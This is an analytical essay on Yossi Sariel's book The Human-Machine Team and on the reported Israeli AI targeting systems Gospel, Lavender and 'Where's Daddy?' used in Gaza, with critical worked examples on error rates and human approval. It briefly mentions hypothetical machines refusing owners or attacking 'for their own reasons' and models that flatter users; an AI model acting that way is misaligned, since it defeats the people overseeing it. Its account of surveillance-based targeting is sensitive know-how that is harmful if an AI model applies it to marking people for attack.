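# Brigadier General Y.S., The Human-Machine Team and the case for AI-driven military targeting

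## Who is Brigadier General Y.S., and what does the book argue?

*The Human-Machine Team*, by Brigadier General Y.S. (2021), is a short book about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The author, an Israeli intelligence officer, argues that people and machines working as a team can reach conclusions neither could reach alone, and that armies and intelligence agencies should reorganise around such teams. His main military example is a future war against Hezbollah, the armed movement in Lebanon, in which a "targets machine" would suggest places to attack.

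The book became international news in April 2024, six months into Israel's war in Gaza. On 5 April The Guardian, a British newspaper, named the author as Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses communications. The article, *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail* (Davies and McKernan, 2024), called the book a blueprint for the AI systems the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) were using in the war. If that is right, the reasoning behind a secret military programme had been on public sale for about three years.

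### The author and the book's origin

By the time The Guardian named him, Sariel had spent more than two decades in the military, most of them in intelligence. He wrote the book during a year as a student at the National Defense University, a US military institution in Washington that trains senior officers and officials from many countries. The latest works he cites date from February 2019, so he was probably there in 2018–19. He took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021 and published the book the same year. According to Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024), he announced his resignation in September 2024, after the intelligence failures that preceded Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

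The book's electronic edition left a digital trail that revealed Y.S.'s name. Misbar's *Investigative Journalists Not Arab Hackers Exposed the Commander of Israel's Intelligence Unit* (2024) corrected a later rumour that an Arab hacker had exposed him.

Amos Harel had already reported the general's job in an article about the book for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The writer Arnon Grunberg quotes the article at length in *Synergy*, an undated blog post. Harel calls the author "Brig. Gen. Y." and says he commands Unit 8200. The article also refers to Aviv Kochavi as the IDF's chief of staff, a post Kochavi left in January 2023, so it must be more than a year older than The Guardian's story. The Guardian added the author's full name and the connection to Gaza.

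Harel found it hard to recall another senior Israeli officer who had published a book on his own professional methods while still in service. Grunberg wondered why anyone in that position would do so, and thought vanity "a bit of a shallow answer". The Guardian's reporters leaned towards ambition as the reason. Boing Boing's *UK media exposes name of Yossi Sariel, Israeli intelligence chief* (2024) quotes their remark that Sariel wanted to become a "thought leader". The introduction gives a plainer explanation, which is that the book is for officers, officials and managers who must lead organisations through a change they do not yet understand.

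The book reads much like a management book. Part 1 explains the idea of the human-machine team and its military uses, part 2 sets out a programme for building such teams, and part 3 gives a plan of action. The last chapter recommends a weekly review of what an organisation will do in the next four days, four weeks, four months and four years. Many of the footnotes cite popular books on business and technology, and some still contain a proofreader's unanswered queries. Sariel gives no test results for any system. He argues from experience and analogy, so readers have to take much of what he says on trust.

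### Machine learning, targets and weapons

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than written rules. The software adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers fit thousands of examples that people have labelled, then applies those numbers to new cases. Brigadier General Y.S. illustrates this with face recognition in chapter 2. A trained network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the computer compares this list with the ones it holds for known people.

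Y.S. follows the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in defining prediction as using the information one has to fill in information that is missing. A prediction in this sense need not be about the future. Guessing who is in a photograph, or what a building contains right now, is also a prediction.

A military target is a person, place or object that an armed force plans or considers attacking. The laws of war allow attacks on fighters and on objects that contribute to the enemy's military action, and forbid attacks aimed at civilians. Every entry on a target list therefore depends on a factual claim, such as that a man is a fighter or that a house hides a rocket launcher.

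A decision-support system recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself. Sariel does not define either term, but his plan for targeting is decision support, since he insists that people and machines make the decisions together. Elsewhere in the book he wants more automation in weapons, vehicles and drones, but he does not say how much of the final decision to attack he would leave to them.

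### What people do and what machines do

The preface opens with the murder of eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in October 2018. Brigadier General Y.S. asks the reader to imagine that an unfamiliar mobile phone in the compound had set off a warning light, a camera had recognised the gunman in the car park, and a computer had linked his face to his gun licence and his online posts about Jews and migrants. The gunman was not on any watch list. Y.S. argues that no number of analysts could have picked out the gunman beforehand, and that a machine could not have decided on its own that he was worth investigating.

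Grunberg found it worrying that an unknown phone in a place of worship was enough to set off an alarm, and he pointed out that an attacker who knew about the system would leave his phone at home. Both objections seem fair. The example also relies on hindsight, because it starts from a known murderer and works back to the signs. It leaves out how many harmless people with a new phone, a gun licence and ugly opinions the same system would flag.

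The general thesis follows from this story. A machine can extract more information from a large body of data than people can, but according to the opening pages it "can't understand context, doesn't have feelings or ethics", and cannot think in original ways. People have these capacities but are very bad at processing so much data. Sariel therefore proposes combining the two, which he calls "super-cognition".

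Chapter 1 uses games to illustrate the division of labour between people and machines. Computers beat the best players of chess and Go, but no computer had invented a comparable game. Similarly, a machine might one day lay out options for a government choosing between peace and war, but people would still have to decide. In Chapter 2, Sariel imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov teaming up with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. He is certain that the pair would never lose again.

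His picture of how the partners should treat each other comes from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary. *Havruta*, an Aramaic word for companionship, is the practice of studying texts with a partner. In Sariel's telling, Rabbi Yohanan, the head of a religious academy, sees a gang leader named Reish Lakish hauling big logs across a river and tells him that such strength belongs to the study of Torah. Reish Lakish answers that looks like the rabbi's belong to a woman. They agree that Reish Lakish will study Torah and marry Yohanan's sister, who is even better-looking. The two men become study partners and think together for years.

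Then Reish Lakish dies, and the cleverest student in the academy takes his place. After a while Yohanan tells his new partner that he wants to die. Shocked, the student asks why. Yohanan explains that Reish Lakish used to give him 24 reasons why each of his ideas was wrong, and the two of them had to work out a better one, but the student gives him 24 reasons why he is right, so they learn nothing new. Sariel ends with "Havruta or death!", a saying that he also credits to the Talmud.

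The story sets a demanding standard, which is that a useful partner raises objections. But in Sariel's practical cases, the machine does not object as Reish Lakish did. His fullest example, in chapter 3, is about finding attackers who act alone with a kitchen knife or the family car, as in the wave of attacks that Israel faced in October 2015. People first set the limits and supply the characteristics of past attackers. People and machine then work out a profile together, the machine searches the data for individuals who fit it, and people check the names and decide how to act. The person at the end has to come up with any objections without the machine's help.

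Sariel says this method prevented "tens of lone-wolf terror attacks every month". He gives no supporting figures, and it is hard to see how anyone could count prevented attacks. He writes that such attackers sometimes do not know the day before that they will attack. If so, nobody can be sure that a person arrested in advance would have attacked.

### FAST, data and the commercial cloud

The programme for building these teams is called FAST, which stands for foundations, acceleration and singularity time. Brigadier General Y.S. writes in chapter 5 that the whole book has been leading up to it.

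Y.S. argues that an organisation should build its technical foundations first, and that if it can afford only one investment, it should be this one. It has to gather as much data as it can, secret and public, of as many kinds as possible, and store and label all of it with cloud technology, meaning large shared data centres that users reach over a network. It also needs powerful computers and what he calls a "closed-open-closed" network, in which secret material stays sealed off from outsiders but can still be combined with information from the open internet. For example, an employee takes a picture on a private smartphone and sends it into the classified system, where it merges with secret data. He compares this infrastructure to sewer pipes, which nobody sees but every neighbourhood needs.

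Sariel's emphasis on data leads him to the technology companies. Only firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft had large enough clouds, so in chapter 4 he considers how a security agency could use Amazon's and still feel safe. He treats the CIA's decision to work with Amazon as a first step. He wants security organisations to get about 80% of their digital products from outside suppliers, up from the typical 20%, and governments to deal with the big data companies as the United States deals with Lockheed Martin and Boeing. This would make private companies part of a country's military machinery, and he writes far more about how to bring it about than about what might go wrong.

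Acceleration means choosing a few tasks that AI can improve soon and working intensively on them. Y.S.'s candidates include cyber operations, border security, target production, and the analysis of recordings and images. He predicts that within five years machines could take over more than 80% of the tasks of analysts who listen to recordings. He also proposes small units in which soldiers work beside robots. Singularity time, the last part, means setting up departments and laboratories to think about a distant future that now looks absurd.

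### The "no choice" argument

In chapter 6, Brigadier General Y.S. reports that the first thing several American leaders told him was "We have no choice," and he agrees that they must move quickly. China had published a plan in 2017 to dominate the world market in AI. It was spending tens of billions of dollars, joining its military and civilian research, and using its looser limits on data collection to build enormous databases. One estimate he cites put China's share of the world's data at 20% by 2020 and possibly more than 30% by 2030. Russia was spending much less but aimed to make 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025, and Vladimir Putin had told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

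This argument has some merit, because a country that falls far behind in a decisive technology may not get a second chance. It gives a state a reason to be good at AI, but it doesn't show that a particular use, such as finding people to kill, is accurate or wise, which Sariel also needs to show. Beijing and Moscow can also make the same argument about Washington, in which case all three will develop AI faster without becoming safer.

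Sariel warns that AI without laws and ethics could undermine freedom, and observes that Google knows more about people than Stalin ever did. He also suspects that China and Russia would sign a set of rules and then ignore them. He gives the subject one short paragraph in chapter 6, and a few pages later advises the United States to learn from China's data strategy.

### Machines with reasons of their own

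Brigadier General Y.S. is mostly relaxed about the larger dangers of AI. He rejects both the view that machines are about to replace humanity and the view that AI is just more mathematics. He treats general AI, a machine that matches a person across the full range of mental tasks, as an idea about the future, and he calls a self-aware "Terminator" robot unrealistic. Yet chapter 5 describes what he calls singularity moments, such as the morning a car refuses to drive its owner to work or a machine decides to attack a target "for its own reasons". He wants a unit inside the security establishment to prepare in case such a time comes.

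He assumes that a machine of this kind would have feelings and an understanding of context at least as advanced as a person's. That seems too comforting, because a system without feelings can still do something its operators never wanted if its training rewarded the wrong thing.

Some of his other assumptions are out of date. His main sources on AI date from 2018 and early 2019, and he does not discuss large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models can follow the context of long documents and conversations. He writes in chapter 1 that machines can exchange information but cannot think as a group, but AI agents now work in teams and check one another's results. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot think in original ways. The chess example no longer holds either,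 since the best programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

His point about ethics has held up better. A language model can discuss the ethics of an attack at length, but it can't be held responsible for one. A model can now serve as the study partner and give an officer 24 objections to a plan in seconds. The officer has to ask for them, though, because models trained on people's approval tend to agree with the user, which was Yohanan's complaint about the student.

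## How would the book's "targets machine" work, and why does the author want one?

Sariel wants a targets machine because he is unhappy with how Israel's recent wars have ended. In chapter 3, he looks back to 1956 and 1967, when Israel clearly beat its enemies. Both sides still believe they won the 1973 war. More recent operations left the army with a sense of *hachmatza*, Hebrew for a missed opportunity. He cites the Winograd Commission, the official Israeli inquiry into the 2006 war in Lebanon, which concluded that the IDF had missed a chance to defeat Hezbollah. He adds that fifteen years of operations in Gaza had produced no definitive result.

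Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel during the 33 days of the 2006 war. By the time Sariel wrote, it had more than 100,000, more and more of them guided, and planned to fire thousands a day in the next war. It keeps the launchers among homes in towns and villages, so they are hard to find and hard to hit without killing people who live nearby. JINSA's *Israel's Next Northern War* (2018) put Hezbollah's firepower above that of 95% of the world's conventional militaries. JINSA is a Washington institute that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel.

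### The human bottleneck

Sariel wants the machine because he thinks an army needs new targets every day. Firing from a distance, with aircraft, artillery and guided missiles, used to support ground troops, but he thinks it has become the main way to win. To win decisively, he argues, an army has to leave its enemy worse off each day than the day before, so that the enemy wants to stop. But the army prepares most of its targets before the war. Within weeks or months, nobody can be sure that a launcher is still in the house where an analyst found it, and many launchers will move as soon as the fighting starts.

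People cannot refill the list fast enough, a problem Sariel calls the human bottleneck. Preparing 80,000 targets by hand would take thousands of investigators years, and he claims that no number of people would be enough during a war. He thinks people are too slow at both finding and approving targets, and that a team of people and machines can "blast the bottleneck wide open". The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham later opened his article investigating Lavender, a system reported to mark individuals as suspected militants, with this passage.

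Sariel imagines a war against Hezbollah in 2035, with 80,000 targets ready before the fighting and 1,500 new ones every day during it. In this scenario Hezbollah has more than 200,000 rockets and 1,000 AI drones. The target figures do not refer to Gaza. They are not a forecast either, because Sariel does not explain how he arrived at them, and a few lines earlier he writes of "thousands" of new targets a day.

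He also wants better targets, which he calls "targets in context". For each one, the army would know whether fighters were manning the launcher and whether a strike would harm civilians, so that it could attack at the right time. This is hard because the machine has to be right about the launcher, the fighters and the civilians at once. If each answer were right 80% of the time and the mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right only about half the time.

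Sariel is fairly convincing about how slowly people find targets. AFCEA, a US association for military communications specialists, quotes Tal Mimran, an Israeli expert on the laws of war, saying that an air campaign uses up its best prepared targets in three or four weeks and that human teams struggle to supply enough new ones. The IDF's leaders agreed. In JNS's *IDF identifies as many targets in a month as it did*, Aviv Kochavi said that the army had connected its existing sensors to AI and now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two. That would make it six to twelve times as fast, although the number of targets doesn't show how many are correct.

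The claim about approval is harder to accept. A flow of 1,500 targets a day is about one a minute, round the clock. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 officers on eight-hour shifts. At two hours each, the army would need 375 officers. They would need the training to judge a target and the authority to reject it, so they might be scarce, but an army preparing for a major war could probably find them. Those officers could not do other work, however. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that commanders would probably want several human sources to cross-check a machine's target, which would occupy many analysts and cancel some of the time saved.

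The step from more targets to a shorter war is the weakest, because it depends on what the enemy is fighting for. JINSA thought Hezbollah knew it could not beat the IDF militarily, and expected it to seek a political victory instead by exposing civilians to harm and then presenting Israel as their murderer. If that is right, each strike on the wrong house would kill the people inside and also help Hezbollah, so a faster supply of targets would be an advantage only if the targets were accurate.

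### From data to a list of targets

Brigadier General Y.S. lists seven steps for building the machine: gathering data, preparing it, choosing a model, training, evaluation, tuning and prediction. These are the usual steps of a machine-learning project. In chapter 5 he repeats them, in places almost word for word, for a machine that finds computer viruses.

The machine would use data on the battlefield and the population, including images, mobile phone data, phone contacts and social media connections. Sariel compares the machine to Facebook, which uses machine learning to suggest friends. Engineers would have to store the data so that the machine can link different kinds. He wants an analyst to be able to search for a person who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, drove north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. Each part of this search may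 draw on a different source, and he warns that if one source is missing, the rest can be worthless.

Next, a model turns recorded facts about people and places, called features, into a judgement about whether a place hides a launcher. Sariel would combine a few strong features with hundreds or thousands of weak ones. The strong features come from secret data and tie information to a specific location. Each weak feature adds a little, and his examples are sharing a WhatsApp group with a member of Hezbollah, getting a new phone every few months and often changing address. Analysts' past searches can supply more features, such as who usually sleeps at 11 p.m. but has lately been awake between 1 and 4 a.m., or where someone has planted greenery for no apparent reason.

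The greenery is a clever example, since it might be hiding something, but the other features fit many innocent people. A cousin, a plumber or a local reporter can share a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, and people who are short of money or have fled their homes may change phones and addresses often. Sariel would reply that no weak feature decides anything alone, and that the features are powerful because they are many and varied. This is reasonable as long as they don't all go wrong together, but a war can change the addresses, phones and sleeping hours of a whole town in the same week.

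In training, engineers repeatedly run the model on the data and correct it, for example if it gives too much weight to patterns in pictures. Sariel would build it with a "control group" of targets that the army knows exist. Engineers evaluate the model by testing it on data they didn't use in training. After tuning it, they put in secret and public data about Lebanon, and the machine suggests new places where launchers may be.

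Engineers can use a control group of known launchers to measure how many launchers the model finds, but not how often it flags a harmless house. To measure that, they also need many houses that someone has checked and found to be harmless. Sariel does not mention such houses. The known launchers are also the ones that older methods found, so the model may learn to look for launchers that Hezbollah hid badly.

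Sariel's account of tuning is muddled too. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose for the learning process, such as how complicated the model may become, but he writes as if they were features that deserve more weight. Engineers who change a model after seeing its test results need to test it again on fresh data, because otherwise the score will overstate how well it performs. Sariel's plan omits this second test and goes straight from tuning to prediction.

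### What is a "match"?

On evaluation, Brigadier General Y.S. writes that "a 70% or 80% match is good enough", but he does not say what has to match what. He could mean the share of real launchers that the machine finds, the share of all its answers that are right, or the share of flagged places that really hide a launcher (its precision). These numbers can be very different for the same machine.

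As an invented example, suppose an area has 100,000 sites and 2,000 of them hide launchers. The model finds 80% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites.

| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The army could truthfully say that this model finds 80% of the launchers and is right about almost 95% of all sites, even though only 1,600 of the 6,500 sites it flags, about one in four, hide a launcher. Harmless sites outnumber launchers by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false positives. A model that flagged nothing would be useless, but it would be right about 98% of the sites. To reach a precision of 80% while finding the same 1,600 launchers, the model could wrongly flag only 400 of the harmless sites, or about 0.4%.

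A list in which one in four sites has a launcher would be very useful for deciding where to send a drone or an analyst, because someone searching at random would find a launcher at only one site in fifty. But it would be terrible for deciding where to bomb, because three in four sites would have no launcher. People could check the sites first, but to find 1,500 real launchers a day they would have to check about 6,100 suggestions, so the approval bottleneck would come back four times as large.

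The kindest reading is that Sariel meant precision. Even then, a list of 80,000 targets would contain 16,000 wrong ones at 80% and 24,000 at 70%, and the army would add another 300 to 450 wrong ones every day of the war. Sariel doesn't calculate these numbers. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, warns that algorithms can outdo people at spotting patterns at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". It adds that they help with masses of data if the target has a definable signature. Hezbollah has good reason to make sure that its launchers don't have one.

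### Starting from a place or a person

In chapter 7, Brigadier General Y.S. says an organisation must decide how its data about people and places fit together. In war, he writes, the army first marks a location and then looks at the people there. To stop a terrorist attack, it often starts with a person who may want to commit one and then tries to find him. His "smart border" also starts from a place. The army picks a stretch of border, gathers its history and the faces usually seen there, adds cameras, drones and phone detection, and has a machine report anything unusual.

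His features for the targets machine blur this distinction. WhatsApp groups and new phones are facts about people, while a launcher is in a particular place. The machine has to get from a suspicious man to a particular building, and Sariel does not explain how. It could be right about the man but wrong about his house, which may contain only his family.

His only claim of practical success comes from the search for lone attackers, which starts with people. After each attack in the wave of October 2015, he writes, Israeli intelligence realized that there must have been some sign. He says that checking everyone by hand would have taken more than 20,000 analysts and 20 million years. He gives the same figures for the Pittsburgh gunman and for breaking the German Enigma code in the Second World War, so he probably uses them to mean a very large amount of work.

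The bookseller Managementboek says the author won the Israel Defense Prize for an AI-based anti-terrorism project. This may well be the same project, and the prize suggests that people with access to the details thought highly of it. However, his claim to have prevented tens of attacks a month still lacks evidence.

Finding lone attackers is also a harder statistical problem than finding launchers, because attackers are rarer. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 people in a population of a million are going to attack, and that the machine has the same error rates as before. It would flag 80 of the attackers and almost 50,000 other people, so only about one in 600 of the people flagged would be an attacker.

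Police can still rank the names on a list like that, look more closely at the worst cases and talk to someone's family. They may do real harm by arresting an innocent man, but they can release him, whereas nobody can undo an air strike. So even if Sariel's monthly figure is correct, it is weak evidence that a similar method would be good at choosing what to bomb.

### The difficulties Sariel raises

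Brigadier General Y.S. acknowledges some of the problems, including that machine learning needs thousands of past examples while each war is a singular event. In chapter 4 he says that an army cannot choose a model based on previous wars and use it in the current one, and he asks whether AI can be used at all in such an event. His answer, already given in chapter 3, is that "the data is not singular". He argues that the army should build its model from the data for the current conflict, not from the characteristics of the event.

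That is a decent answer for the years before a war, when phones, cars and buildings produce millions of ordinary records. It is weaker once the war begins, when Sariel wants 1,500 new targets a day, because he says himself that everything changes then.

Enemies will also try to mislead the machine. Sariel mentions this in chapter 3 but suggests no defence, and he worries mainly that such difficulties will confuse security organisations and stop them from embracing AI. He is more realistic about computer viruses in chapter 5, where he explains that an attacker can alter a virus slightly and use it again. Hezbollah could do something similar by leaving phones at home or planting greenery in fifty villages. In Sariel's favour, a model with thousands of features is harder to fool than one with three, but if a trick works, a bomb meant for a launcher may fall on a village that never had one.

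Sariel raises the ethical difficulty at the end of chapter 4, where he asks, "Are we going to take human lives based on AI?" He also asks whether an army should attack a target with people in it just because machine learning has picked the time and place. He does not answer either question there or in the remaining five chapters. His short paragraph on laws and ethics in chapter 6 does not mention killing. In chapter 8, he recommends new units to produce targets from big data, but does not discuss when they should not do so.

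The book comes closest to answering this question in chapter 3, before raising it. Sariel writes that the team of people and machines "helps monitor ethical issues", and that its decisions are therefore "mutual decisions" rather than "machine decisions". A footnote refers readers to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* on whether autonomous weapons can be used safely.

It is hard to know what a mutual decision would be in practice, because Sariel does not say whether the officer can overrule the machine, how much of the evidence the officer sees, or who is responsible for a mistake. His method for lone attackers ends with a human check, but the seven steps for the targets machine end with prediction. He may have assumed there would be a human check here too, but he also counts human approval as part of the bottleneck he wants to remove.

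## What AI targeting systems were reported in Gaza, and how closely do they match the book?

When Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023, its army already had software that did some of what Sariel had described. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, whose reporters interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. The army has confirmed parts of their account and denied others.

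### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends places to attack. The army publicized it in a press release on 2 November 2023, so its existence is not disputed. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* added accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community.

Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people, gives the best description of how the Gospel works. Soldiers use it to query a huge store of intelligence they call "the pool", which includes intercepted communications, satellite footage and material from social networks. Hundreds of predictive algorithms search this data, and the Gospel returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation,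 and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank.

One of the algorithms searches thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

The Post also writes that, according to the press release, the Gospel had helped the army bomb 12,000 targets. That number looks too high, because it would mean that the Gospel had contributed to every target bombed. +972 Magazine gives a total of 15,000 targets for the first 35 days of the war, or about 11,600 by 2 November at a steady rate. The 12,000 may be all the targets the army had attacked by then.

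### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which opens with Sariel's book, revealed the Lavender system on 3 April. The reporters relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They said Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

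In *Questions and Answers* (2024), Human Rights Watch inferred from a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200 that the likely method was "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers use this technique when they have examples of what they want to find but no reliable examples of what they don't. Here the examples are known militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, because some of them may be militants whom Israel has not identified. The software learns what the known militants have in common and then scores other people by their resemblance to those militants.

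A resemblance score must be corrected before it can be read as a probability. If Israel already knew a random fifth of all militants, there would be five militants for each known one among people with any given set of features, so engineers could multiply the score by five. This correction fails if the known militants are unusual. They probably were, since a senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people it now wanted to find. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data also included civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants.

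Somebody also has to choose the score at which a person becomes a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, or one resident in 62. One of them said this was a peak and that the number rose and fell as the army moved the threshold. On days when they were short of targets, they lowered the threshold. An Israeli estimate in +972's earlier article put Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000, but this does not prove that Lavender marked too many people, because Lavender also covers Islamic Jihad.

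Six anonymous witnesses are a decent basis for a story about a secret programme, though outsiders cannot question them. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, wrote that The Guardian had confirmed the report. But the officer he quotes from The Guardian uses the same words as an officer quoted in +972's article, so the two newsrooms evidently shared at least one source.

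The lecture is better corroboration. +972 obtained footage and slides in which the speaker, "Colonel Yoav", explains that the machine learns from lists of known militants and finds other "dangerous people" who resemble them. Human Rights Watch says only that the machine was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Eight months after +972's article, three people described Lavender and its scores to The Washington Post, although some of them may also have spoken to +972.

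### From a name to a house

Lavender gives each person a score, but an airstrike also requires a location. +972's sources said that the army's surveillance systems could easily link people in Gaza to their family homes. Officers entered the marked names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. An officer then marked the house for bombing.

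Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool which does this, but could not confirm any other technical details. It says the tool uses the location of mobile phones. A phone's location is an unreliable guide to where its owner is, especially in a war, when people lose their phones, swap them or lend them to relatives. Even if the phone belongs to the right man, Human Rights Watch doubts that tracking by phone masts or GPS is accurate enough on its own to place him in a particular building.

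### What the military denies

The army replied most fully in a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Schrader reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also said every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander.

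Some of this is compatible with what the officers said. They agreed that a person formally approved each strike, and a list of 37,000 suspects is not a list of confirmed operatives. They disagreed with the army about how much checking analysts did and whether the software makes predictions. A database stores what analysts have recorded about a man, whereas the officers described a program that estimates whether he is a militant even if no analyst has looked at him.

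The officers are more believable than the army on prediction, because Colonel Yoav had described such a system in a lecture at Tel Aviv University before the war. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The army could reply that he meant some other tool, but its denial would still fail, because it covers every AI system and not only Lavender. Its best defence may be that the denial is in the present tense. The statement dates from April 2024, and by then, according to +972's sources, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk.

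The denial is also hard to reconcile with the army's own publicity. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel had helped it identify enemy combatants as well as equipment.

### Comparing the systems with the book

| | Sariel's targets machine | The Gospel | Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New targets every day in a war with Hezbollah | New targets for the air campaign in Gaza | Finding militants, then catching them at home |
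| Data | Images, phone data, contacts, social media | Intercepts, satellite images, sensors, social networks | Surveillance of most residents, phone locations |
| Output | Places that may hide launchers | Coordinates of tunnels, rockets and buildings | A score for each person, then an alert |
| Scale | 80,000 before the war and 1,500 a day during it (imagined) | 100 new targets a day in May 2021 | Up to 37,000 people |
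| Who approves | People and machine, in "mutual decisions" | An analyst, then a senior officer | An intelligence officer and a field commander, according to the army |

The Gospel matches the book's targets machine more closely than Lavender does. Its search for hidden fabric is very like Sariel's suggestion to look for unexplained greenery, since both examine a piece of ground for signs of what is under it. Lavender looks more like his method for finding lone attackers, since both search a population for people who resemble known cases.

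This division between people and places does not hold for family homes. According to +972 Magazine, the Gospel also recommends attacking private houses where suspected militants live. The Washington Post calls the Gospel an umbrella system that takes in estimates from various other algorithms, so a Lavender score could perhaps contribute to a Gospel recommendation. Sariel's plan also did not clearly separate people from places.

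"Where's Daddy?" links a suspicious man to a particular building, a step that Sariel left out. The officer also learns whether the man is there, which is part of what Sariel called targets in context. Sariel wanted this kind of knowledge partly so that an army could avoid harming civilians, but +972's sources said that the army usually struck at night, when the man was at home with his family.

Many accounts of Lavender mention the book's own examples of clues, such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone or address. +972 Magazine took these examples from the book and did not attribute them to its six officers, and Human Rights Watch also used the book to suggest what might raise a person's score. Citing these two accounts as evidence that Lavender resembles the book would therefore be circular. Only the Post attributes these features to people who knew the system, and it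 did so after +972 had made the examples famous. Its sources also mentioned being named in Hamas's files, a feature that +972 had not taken from the book.

Sariel imagined targeting on a much larger scale than anyone has reported. Even in the first 35 days of the war, when the bombing was exceptionally heavy, the army attacked about 430 targets a day, less than a third of the 1,500 new targets a day he imagined. The figure of 100 targets a day for 2021 comes from Aviv Kochavi, who said the army had at times produced only 50 a year in Gaza, which would make the increase 730-fold. On another occasion he claimed only that a year's worth of targets now took a month or two to produce, so he seems to have picked an unusually slow period for the comparison.

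The army's official approval procedure is clearer than the book's because it specifies which two officers have to agree. +972 reads Sariel as leaving the decision to attack to people, but that reading is generous, since he writes about mutual decisions.

### Did Sariel foresee these systems?

Y.S. described these systems before the public knew about them, but the army was already working on them. In 2019, around the time he was writing, the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. According to Human Rights Watch, a 2020 article on the army's website described a tool that closely resembles the Gospel. The Post's sources say the army developed Lavender the same year.

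The first reported use in war was during the eleven days of fighting in Gaza in May 2021. Colonel Yoav said the machine had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The Post, which misdates the fighting to June, cites a talk in which a commander of Unit 8200 said data science had helped the army hit 450 targets. That would be roughly 30% of the approximately 1,500 targets the army attacked.

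The book also came out in 2021, so its first readers were learning about something that already existed, although Sariel presented it as a proposal and set his main example in 2035. He may have foreseen some of it when he wrote the manuscript, but he was unusually well placed to do so. Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years by the time he took command in February 2021.

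He had also done similar work himself. After the wave of lone attacks in 2015, he led a large project that expanded surveillance of Palestinians and linked intelligence databases, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. An officer who served under him described the approach as "tracking everyone, all the time". The unit also built a system that rated how dangerous each Palestinian text message was, which is the same basic idea as Lavender, applied to messages.

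### What Sariel did in office

The evidence that Sariel promoted such systems is much stronger. The Washington Post reports that he championed the Gospel and believed that machine learning could greatly speed up filling the target bank. Under the old rules, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources before a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it. Sariel divided the intelligence work into what commanders called "AI factories", each with hundreds of algorithms. Under him and other leaders, the unit also cut Arabic specialists and removed several commanders who seemed resistant to AI. This fits his prediction that machines would soon do most of the work of analysts who listen to recordings.

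Some caution is needed about Sariel's role. Two of the Post's sources are former senior commanders who blame the emphasis on AI for much of the failure to foresee Hamas's attack of 7 October, and they may have an interest in attributing that emphasis to him. He declined to comment. By October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, but he had commanded it for less than three of those ten years. The army used the targeting programme in war about three months after he took over, so he could not have created all of it from that post.

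Sariel also wanted closer ties with technology companies. Goodfriend writes in *Militarised AI* that Sariel wanted to use consultants and shared training to make intelligence units more like AI start-ups. Goodfriend also writes that Microsoft received millions to host development meetings and workshops for Israeli intelligence.

His largest known project with Microsoft followed the book's advice to "migrate to the cloud". +972 Magazine reports that in late 2021 he visited the company's headquarters and won the support of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area for Unit 8200 inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investigation, conducted with The Guardian, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Azure gave the unit room to store the calls of millions of Palestinians, where its own servers could hold those of tens of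 thousands of suspects.

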